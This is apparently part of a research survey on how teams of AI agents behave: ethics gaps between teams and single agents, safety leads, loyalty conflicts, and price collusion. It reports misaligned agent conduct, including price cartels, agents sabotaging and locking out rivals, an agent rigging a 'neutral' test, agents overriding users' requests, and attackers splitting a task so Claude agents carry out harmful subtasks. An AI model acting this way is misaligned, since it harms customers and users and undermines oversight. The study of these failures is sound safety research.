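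For example, one of the single agents answering the bank refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. One team proposed finding profitable customers in postcodes where households earn less than $45,000, steering them towards refinancing, and keeping records to defend the bank against regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

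Human raters saw a similar difference. They judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out, without knowing whether a team had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so it's unclear how much the raters would have agreed with one another, and none of them was an expert in ethics.

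The other two tasks didn't need graders, because the researchers could run the finished software on test data. One program recommends news articles, and the other decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The teams' news programs attracted more views than the single agents' programs but recommended more misinformation. Their sepsis programs saved more money but missed more cases.

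### How a team loses a constraint

Judging by the transcripts, dividing the work was one cause. A single agent sees the whole request, but in a team a manager splits it into parts, and agents tend not to consider anything the manager leaves out of their instructions. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without mentioning any.

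In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that said the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. Of the 50 articles this system recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's system. This may have been a misunderstanding more than an ethical lapse. A tool for moderators could reasonably list the articles most likely to be misinformation first, so the second agent may not have known what the ranking was for.

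Attackers can also split up a task on purpose. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson (2026) describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Nobody deceived the agents in the consultancy this way, but each of them similarly saw only part of the task.

Teams also worked around members who objected. When an agent in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to those still contributing. The communications director then built the proposal from what it received. An agent working alone stops the project when it refuses, but in a team its refusal may only remove it from the work. If each of ten agents independently refused half the time, all ten would refuse only about once in 1,000 attempts. The final proposal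 can therefore come from the least scrupulous members even if no agent has changed its mind.

Some agents only added warnings to a harmful strategy that another agent had suggested, whereas an agent working alone would have replaced it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness training, which makes agents accommodate one another's requests as they would a user's.

Groups can fail to use what their members know even when ethics isn't involved. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An ethical concern that only one or two agents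 have noticed could get lost in the same way.

Discussion alone can make models either more or less permissive. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models answered moral dilemmas alone and after discussion in groups of two or three. When the dilemma was whether to harm one person directly to help more people, all six found the harm more acceptable in a group. But on a set of hard moral questions, *CuriousTogether* (2026) found that single agents too readily called things acceptable and groups too readily called them unacceptable. These groups only discussed a question that every member could see in full, whereas the consultancy's agents also divided up the problem.

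### A sepsis classifier with two incompatible goals

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. They had all worked on the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication, but they tested newer models and many more ways of organising a team.

Their main task is a new version of the sepsis problem. Agents get 400 patient records and build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each patient. The researchers then run the program on 100 new patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, and the researchers tell the agents that a missed case is fatal. The agents have a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

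No program can meet both goals. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

With $1,000 per patient, the hospital can treat only 14. Even a program that never treated anyone unnecessarily would miss half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore have to choose between the goals. The researchers compared the choices of teams with those of single agents using the same model.

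Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could see one another's files but couldn't exchange messages.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59.5 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

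The budget doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos Preview. One of the changes described below raised its teams' average by 84 points, so without that change they must have caught fewer than one in six cases, while a perfect program could have caught half within the budget. Real programs make mistakes, but a score this low suggests that some teams built a program that didn't work, and that nobody noticed or fixed it.

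Teams don't always get worse as models improve. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In an earlier study, Shen and colleagues found that an upgrade can help on one task and not another. When they replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on their sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The large sepsis gaps for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 may mean that later models lost the improvement on sepsis, or that it depended on the team, since coders in the earlier study had to approve one another's work. Either way, a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from how the model behaves on its own, or from a team's success on a different task.

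### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists have long studied it in bystanders who see an emergency and don't help.

Theorists also use the term more formally. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river where the fish die only if both pollute. When both do, either could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Srinivasan and colleagues studied behaviour rather than blame, asking whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

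More agents should make it more likely that somebody checks the whole program. If a lone agent checks 80% of the time, eight coders who decide independently would match that rate if each checked only 18% of the time. The team does worse only if its members become much less likely to check than they would be alone.

To find out whether this happened, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent

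- tested the finished program on real data
- noticed that it was failing patients
- tried to fix the problem.

Averaged across the five models, at least one agent noticed harm in only about 27% of the teams' runs. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the program, notice harm, or try to fix harm they had noticed. Some agents argued that the harm was unavoidable, assigned the repair to someone else, or carried on without saying anything.

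These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. Averaged over all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The gap fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 4 after adding whether anyone had tried to fix it. Most of the reduction came from adding attempted fixes, although agents could hardly fix a problem that they had never tested for.

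This doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they didn't assign who would test or repair the program, so something else about a run could have affected both its testing and its result. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could have been due to chance.

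The agents' restraint is also partly desirable. Developers train agents to follow instructions and stick to their assigned task, and an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work can do damage, as Anthropic's saboteur agents did when they fought over one program. Problems arise when every agent sticks to its own part and nobody has the job of checking the whole.

Some evidence suggests that models put in less effort merely because they expect other agents to be involved. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports such an effect in experiments where no agents exchanged messages. If so, part of the problem may arise before a team begins to work together.

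### What closed the gap

The researchers tried several ways of improving their teams. They added a group chat, or had reviewers approve each coder's work before it counted as finished. The reviewers were dedicated agents, other coders or the project manager, and in some versions they had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Other teams had new rules that made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system or required coders to report concerns to the manager.

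None of these changes worked reliably, but two others did better, especially together. For the *safety document*, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. For the *safety lead*, the manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any file.

The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team.

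| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

With both the document and the lead, teams caught more cases than single agents on four of the models and came within 7 points of them on Opus 4.7. The chat recovered most of the loss for Mythos Preview and none of it for Opus 4.6. The gap between teams and single agents shouldn't be used as a measure of safety, because it can be small even when both could do better. Sonnet 4.6 teams (last row) were almost as good as single agents, but the document and lead improved the teams by 19 points.

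Making one of the eight coders responsible usually worked, but giving all of them responsibility didn't work reliably. This resembles the collective risk game, where too many or too few agents volunteered, and even fully altruistic agents needed a way to decide who would contribute. Appointing a safety lead settles that question in advance. The document seems to work differently, since it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

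The safer programs also cost more to use because they treated more patients. The document and lead moved teams towards the safety goal and away from the business goal, and calling this an improvement assumes that the single agent's balance between the two is roughly right. That is reasonable when missed cases are fatal, but a client with different priorities might disagree when the stakes are lower.

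The results on the news task were weaker. Single agents beat basic teams by 12.4 points on average, and the document and lead together recovered 8.5 of these. The document alone recovered 5.3 points and the lead alone recovered 1.5. The task's safety goal also could not be met with a full list of 50 recommendations. It allowed at most 5% misinformation, but the test data contained only 45 reliable articles, so at least 10% of any full list was misinformation.

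In the consultancy, the researchers replaced the safety lead with an ethics lead who was outside the usual chain of command and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further.

### Does alignment compose?

A property composes if a system has it whenever all its parts do. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", and others make the same claim without "by default". The Gradient Institute, in a 2025 guide to the risks of multi-agent systems, warns that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues more generally that if a developer relies on a model's alignment to justify releasing it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs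 a separate test, the original guarantee hasn't carried over to it. The same problem arises again when the group deals with people and institutions.

It is hard to dispute that good agents don't *guarantee* a good group, since one counterexample is enough to show it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a version of this claim for capabilities. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. The proof needs only three capabilities: a forbidden one and the two it requires. However, it covers only what agents can do, and gives no reason to think that well-meaning agents would choose to leak the file.

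The claim that organisation matters *more* than the agents' alignment needs much stronger evidence. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* with an experiment on 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, considered each application in turn, and the last one decided. With a small Llama model, changing only the order of the agents varied the approval rate from 67% to over 95%, and approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first. With larger models, later agents almost never departed from the first decision.

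Bajaj and colleagues argue that misalignment can't explain these swings, because the agents were the same in every order. Their experiment shows that order matters, but they didn't vary how well aligned the agents were, so they can't tell whether better alignment would have reduced the effect. Shen and colleagues' comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 comes closer to testing this. Changing the model almost closed the gap in two of three settings. The loan experiment also used open models from 2024, and approving more loans isn't inherently better or worse behaviour.

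Its results include an arrangement that avoided the main problems. When the agents voted independently and a judge combined their votes, their order no longer mattered. The small model then approved about 98% of applicants regardless of credit, but the larger Llama model still approved fewer applicants with low credit (75%) than with high credit (90%).

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that instructing more agents to behave ethically can make a group behave worse. He varied how many agents in a group of ten had these instructions and measured harmful group behaviour, such as suppressing dissent. As the number rose, harmful behaviour fell sharply in English but increased in Japanese. The Japanese result didn't hold for all three model families he tested. He also prompted the agents to behave ethically rather than training them to, so the experiment doesn't show that such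 training backfires.

Shen and colleagues make a claim they call "deliberately narrow", that realistic cases exist in which a model follows its specification alone but not in a team. They don't claim that every model has this problem, and they found no clear gap between working alone and in teams for the two GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, while GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format. The researchers also designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work. But their claim is enough to justify testing a team before using it.

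Another reply is that the single agents may never have been fully aligned. Judging from the table, single Mythos Preview agents on the sepsis task caught at most about 75% of cases on average, well short of the safety goal, although they were also trying to control costs.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are an even weaker example of good agents behaving badly as a group. Anderson notes that OpenAI had used models with reduced refusals for cyber tasks, and that the agents probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may still have made each other's behaviour worse. One recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

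If this reply counts every bad result in a group as proof that its members were misaligned, no experiment could show that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* therefore recommends setting the standard in advance instead of inferring misalignment from the outcome. Both studies of Claude teams did this by scoring single agents and teams in the same way. Whatever the explanation, a developer who had tested only single agents would have been wrong about the teams.

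The success of the safety lead is a better reason for optimism. Changing one agent's job made the team much safer, even though the agents' weights and training stayed the same. The agents evidently retained their individual training in the group, and acted on it once one of them had clear responsibility and the power to intervene. This suggests that individual training can carry over to a team, though whether it does may depend on how the team divides its work, which is a more modest conclusion than "alignment does not compose."

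Still, not every sensible-looking structure works. Review failed as a safeguard. When Anthropic had large groups of agents build a computer game, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference to the quality of the result. The evidence for the successful arrangement also comes only from Claude models, in teams where one operator controlled every agent. A safety lead can change any file because everyone works for the same client, but no agent would automatically have that authority over agents serving other people or firms.

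## What happens when each agent serves a different person or firm?

Agents that share a calendar, a code repository or a marketplace often work for different people, which makes the word "prosocial" ambiguous. It can mean being loyal to the agent's own principal, fair to other agents' principals, or considerate towards outsiders who have no agent present, and an agent can't always be all three at once.

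### Loyalty, fairness and outsiders

Agency law sets out what people owe to those they act for. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, turns this law into five duties:

- *loyalty*: never commit the principal to terms worse than their limit
- *obedience*: take binding steps only within the authority granted
- *confidentiality*: don't reveal the principal's limit, weaknesses or sensitive facts
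- *candor*: make no false claims on the principal's behalf
- *diligence*: pursue other remedies when the other side stonewalls.

Of the five duties, only candor directly protects the other side, and none requires an agent to leave the other side a fair share. An agent could fulfil all five and still take nearly all the gain from a deal.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the multi-party loyalty problem. An agent that phones a restaurant or negotiates with a vendor is talking to someone whose interests may conflict with its principal's, and who may flatter or pressure it. If the agent is helpful to whoever it is talking to, it can betray its principal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) proposes training agents to protect their principal's interests and sensitive information under this kind of pressure. Such training could conflict with prosocial training, because an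 agent that gives full weight to the other side's gains has a reason to reveal its principal's negotiating limit whenever that would help a deal go through.

Suppose two agents want the last appointment of the day, which is worth 5 to A's user and 8 to B's. If A's agent gives weight w to B's user, it gives up the slot when 8w > 5, or w > 0.625. Giving it up raises the total gain by 3, but A's user gets nothing and never agreed to the sacrifice. If the two users often compete and each is sometimes the one in greater need, both can gain over time from having agents that give way. But an agent can exploit this arrangement by exaggerating what the slot is worth to its user, since the other agent can't check.

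Some users may also lose out repeatedly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) warns that the agents of well-resourced users might keep taking scarce appointments or bidding opportunities, a pattern that tests of single agents may not reveal.

Outsiders add another conflict. In the earlier example of two shops' pricing agents, each shop gets 2 if both keep prices high and 1 if they compete, and high prices cost the customers 3. Suppose each agent gives weight w to the other shop and v to the customers. It prefers high prices at both shops to competition if

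2 + 2w − 3v > 1 + w

which simplifies to v < (1 + w)/3. An agent that ignores the other shop prefers competition once v is above 1/3, but one that cares about it fully needs v above 2/3. Making agents more considerate towards one another can therefore hurt customers unless the agents also become more considerate towards customers.

Discussion among agents might weaken loyalty too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, some models became more impartial when they discussed moral dilemmas in groups. They endorsed actions that did the most good overall, even when these benefited strangers over familiar people. But none of the models was acting on behalf of a person or firm, so it's unclear whether discussion would make an agent less loyal to its own user.

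### One coordinator or many agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what users lose when each has a separate agent. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users needed the same limited resource. A coordinator (one agent serving all the users) and a team (one agent per user) each handled every scenario. The team's agents could message one another, except in a "silent" version. Current models could handle each user's request separately, so the gap between coordinator and team should mostly reflect coordination, not skill. Earlier tests such as GovSim scored payoffs in a game, while these scenarios scored practical results such as whether a patient got an appointment.

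The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the four environments, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The teams here could exchange messages.

| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

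In the shared-budget task, between 4 and 16 researchers each give an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. The researchers don't state what each job is worth, but they mention deadlines and consequences that let an agent infer priorities. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of what the best possible plan would achieve. Teams whose agents didn't communicate scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

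As teams grew, a smaller share of their agents did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents were active, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of 16. For Sonnet 5, the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. The pattern resembles the diffusion of responsibility in teams with one goal, but here an idle agent also neglects its own user, so selfishness can't explain it. Larger teams didn't use the budget well, which suggests that idle agents weren't mainly giving way to more important jobs, though some may have been. The larger teams' lower scores were associated with fewer active agents, later starts and, above all, more tokens spent on work that never got finished.

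The models also differed in how they treated other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another agent's job without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so agents that respected other users less may have served the group better. The interference may not have caused the higher scores, though, since agents in those runs may simply have been more active. Opus 5 also divided the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did. Whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more prosocial in this task depends on whether "prosocial" refers to the total value produced or to how an agent treats each person.

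Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size improved. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even when the lead could only give advice. The other agents could have ignored that advice, so they seem to have been willing to give way for a more valuable job once the lead had ranked them.

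The release queue supports this explanation. Four users each want a fix merged into a shared program before a deadline, but there isn't time to test all four. The teams merged the more valuable fix first in only 19–49% of pairs, no better than a random order. The coordinator did so in 97–100%. When the researchers told Opus 5 agents the release manager's priorities, the team did about as well as the best arrangement with a lead, which reached 97% of the best possible value. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told to drop the last fix. This meant leaving out one user's fix, and loyalty to that user didn't prevent it.

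### Full calendars and unread messages

In the clinic task, patients with urgent problems call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move somebody's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that person. A run succeeds for an urgent patient only if the patient is seen by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new appointment. Each caller has a separate agent, 17 to 52 in all. In half of the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in one call ("assembled"), and in the other half they arrive over two to five calls ("scattered"). The table gives the success rates in percent.

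| | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 71.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6 | 56.9 | 96.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2 | 44.9 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3 | 67.9 | 92.1 | 82.5 |

Three of the five models lost most of their ability to coordinate only when the facts were scattered. Opus 5 did about equally badly whether or not they were scattered, so missing information can't have been its main problem. In 80% of the scattered cases that its teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They may have been misguidedly considerate of the patient who already had the slot, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish their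 reasons. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a substitute, such as a place on a waiting list or advice to go to an emergency department.

Direct messages didn't help much in the clinic. For every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it, and Opus 5's teams did 11.5 percentage points better without it. Agents that couldn't message each other could still read shared patient notes.

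The strongest set of new instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. It told every agent not to replace a same-day visit with any alternative, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. These results show that the teams could do the job. Both teams also beat the coordinators in the table, but those coordinators worked without the new instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that separate agents are better. An instruction about whose appointment should take priority settled a question that each agent had been deciding in its own way.

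In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a shared meal, restaurant booking or trip for 4 to 16 people. One person makes a request, such as paying more than an equal share so that others can pay less. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. In teams, that person's agent almost always passed the request on, but it reached the agent placing the order in time in only 47–67% of cases. The ordering agent had often completed the order before its pending messages appeared in its context (the text a model can see when it acts).

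To test this explanation, the researchers reran failed episodes and prevented agents from checking out while they had unread messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without this change. Coordinators also did better in the nine scenarios that involved safety, such as one where a user had to eat early because of medication.

More concern for others might still improve some of the assistants' behavior. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against a user's request, such as removing an item the user wanted. Another Claude model judged that Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of runs, though nobody checked its judgments against human ones. Paliskara and colleagues recommend research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their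 users. Their results suggest that such training would work best alongside clear priorities and reliable messages, because even an agent that cares about others can't take into account a request it hasn't read.

### When instructions are incompatible

The users in the shared-budget task could divide the budget, but no compromise could give all three users what they asked for in the Anthropic experiment described earlier. Three copies of one model were rewriting the same program in different languages, and they sabotaged one another. Each agent was only following its own user's instructions, but the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

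Anthropic recorded how the conflicts ended over 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. One agent could shut the others out by force, all but one could give up, or all three could agree to a truce, though some conflicts never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended. Truces typically came after an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. The agents then apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide.

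This is a large improvement, but Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked out the other agents before agreeing to a truce. More capable agents can do damage faster, and some of it might be hard to undo on a real system.

A truce can also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers handed over the project. One agent had privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. To keep their word to their rivals, the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for. This may be a sensible way to end a destructive conflict, but it would have been better to ask the users, who had more right than the agents to settle it.

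Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". The 98% figure fits this conclusion poorly, because Mythos 5, the newest model in the experiment, reached it without new rules or a referee. The experiment can't show why, since Mythos 5 differs from older models in both ability and training. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether an agent considers how others think and will react, which is different from giving weight to their interests.

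### Agents that all do the same thing

Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents who could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

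The flooded job queue described at the start also resulted from this uniformity. One agent requesting a slot many times a second would have been a nuisance, but a group of agents all using this tactic made the queue nearly useless.

Giving every copy the same concern for others wouldn't necessarily fix this. In the collective risk game described earlier, four copies that reason identically from the same information will either all contribute or all refuse, so they never reach the best outcome, in which exactly two contribute. Considerate assistants on a busy service could likewise all wait at once, leaving capacity unused, and then all return when they notice the spare capacity.

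As Anthropic acknowledges, real agents will probably be less uniform than these because they will have different histories and run on different models. But many people use the same few models, and an event such as a sudden shortage could put their agents in similar situations at the same time. A bad habit that looks harmless in one agent could then affect a whole system.

### Cooperation that harms everyone else

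In another of Anthropic's experiments, the problem was too much cooperation rather than too little. Three to eight agents ran competing shops, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. This benefited the shops, but customers would have paid more.

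Conditional cooperation, like tit-for-tat, is enough to keep such an arrangement going. It protects a cartel from price-cutters in the same way that it protects cooperators from free-riders in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose n shops charge the same high price and split the sales. A shop that slightly undercuts the rest can take nearly all the profit for one round, or almost n times its usual share. If the others then drop their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if more than n rounds remain, counting the current one.

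High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to a rival's price cut, which observed prices can't reveal. Agents may also overcharge because they misunderstand their market, and this calls for a different remedy. By this standard, matching prices on a public list suggests collusion but doesn't prove it, while an explicit agreement on minimum prices leaves little doubt that the agents intended to collude.

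Other evidence suggests that collusion-like pricing is common but unstable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three sellers set prices for ten rounds and counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to rank the prompts, and the measure doesn't test whether the sellers would have punished a price cut.

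Results also depend on the mix of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents kept prices above the competitive level. Making the two agents different weakened this effect, but a difference in model size alone did not. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents' prices may settle near the competitive equilibrium or well above it, depending on how sellers deploy the agents and which rivals they meet. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the risk of high prices.

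Researchers disagree on whether telling agents not to collude is enough. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered prices almost to cost, below the competitive equilibrium. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1 agents' prices but left them above that equilibrium. Huang and colleagues also found that warnings were often insufficient when agents could still gain from exploitation. The studies used different models, markets and wording, any of which could explain the disagreement. Even when the instruction worked, it created a conflict of loyalties, because agents that priced below the competitive equilibrium lost their sellers profit that could have been earned without colluding.

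Agents can also gang up on another agent. Huang and colleagues had agents A, B and C share one processor, which they could afford to use during only 20 hours. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A used this power after its first stage, and it always chose C. C often returned the favour, explaining once, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance". When favours were free, A and C tended to finish both stages while B finished nothing.

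The alliance increased the number of finished jobs, although it looks like simple selfishness. If the agents had kept to the original queue, the first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded a second stage. With the alliance, two agents finished their jobs. Measured by finished jobs, the alliance improved social welfare, even though it shut B out completely. Charging $80 for each favour made the alliance temporary and spread the processor time more widely, but only A finished both stages.

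### Habits that outlast the reason for them

Once agents have learned to break a rule together, changing their incentives may not stop them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading a complete log, but the log was always too long to send, so agents following the rule would have rejected everything. They earned points for judging correctly whether the work was sound. Accepting usually earned more, and pairs began to accept work based on short summaries.

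Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and replayed it with one thing changed. When told that the rewards had stopped, pairs still accepted each other's work in 56% of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If a fresh agent replaced one partner after the rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted its partner's work, but the experienced agent still accepted the newcomer's in 56–99% of its decisions. If the rewards continued, the newcomer often picked up the habit, even when the two agents ran on different models. Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit in every case.

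"Collusion" may be too strong a word for this, because the agents couldn't approve any work without breaking a rule. They had learned to get around the rule, and they checked work properly once they could. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty work, the experienced agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Still, a developer who tested only fresh copies would have seen them reliably keep the rule. Meeting a partner changes an agent's memory but not its training, and the agent can carry a bad habit from that memory into its dealings with the next partner.

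### Which failures shrink with newer models?

Newer Claude models are better at some parts of working with other agents. They end conflicts more peacefully and are harder to deceive. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Being harder to deceive should help agents that deal with strangers, who may have reasons to mislead them.

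Newer models also interfere less with one another's work on shared code, partly because they avoid collaborating. When 80 agents built a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that both shared files and got their changes accepted. These agents all had the same goal, so the improvement may not extend to agents whose users want different things.

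Newer models have not always colluded less than older ones. Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses, puts several models in charge of competing vending machines at one location. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that the newer Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

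Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its vending-machine games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later moved towards it anyway. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Customers are better off when an agent breaks a cartel agreement than when it keeps one.

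By September, this behaviour had disappeared in the next Claude model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 never colluded in four games, although it considered doing so and decided against it about thirty times. That is a small sample, but the repeated refusals make it unlikely that Opus 5.5 just missed the opportunity. When each model ran a machine alone for a simulated year, Opus 5.5 earned about $9,200, less than Opus 5's $11,200. Refusing to collude can't explain the difference, because an agent running alone has no rivals to collude with.

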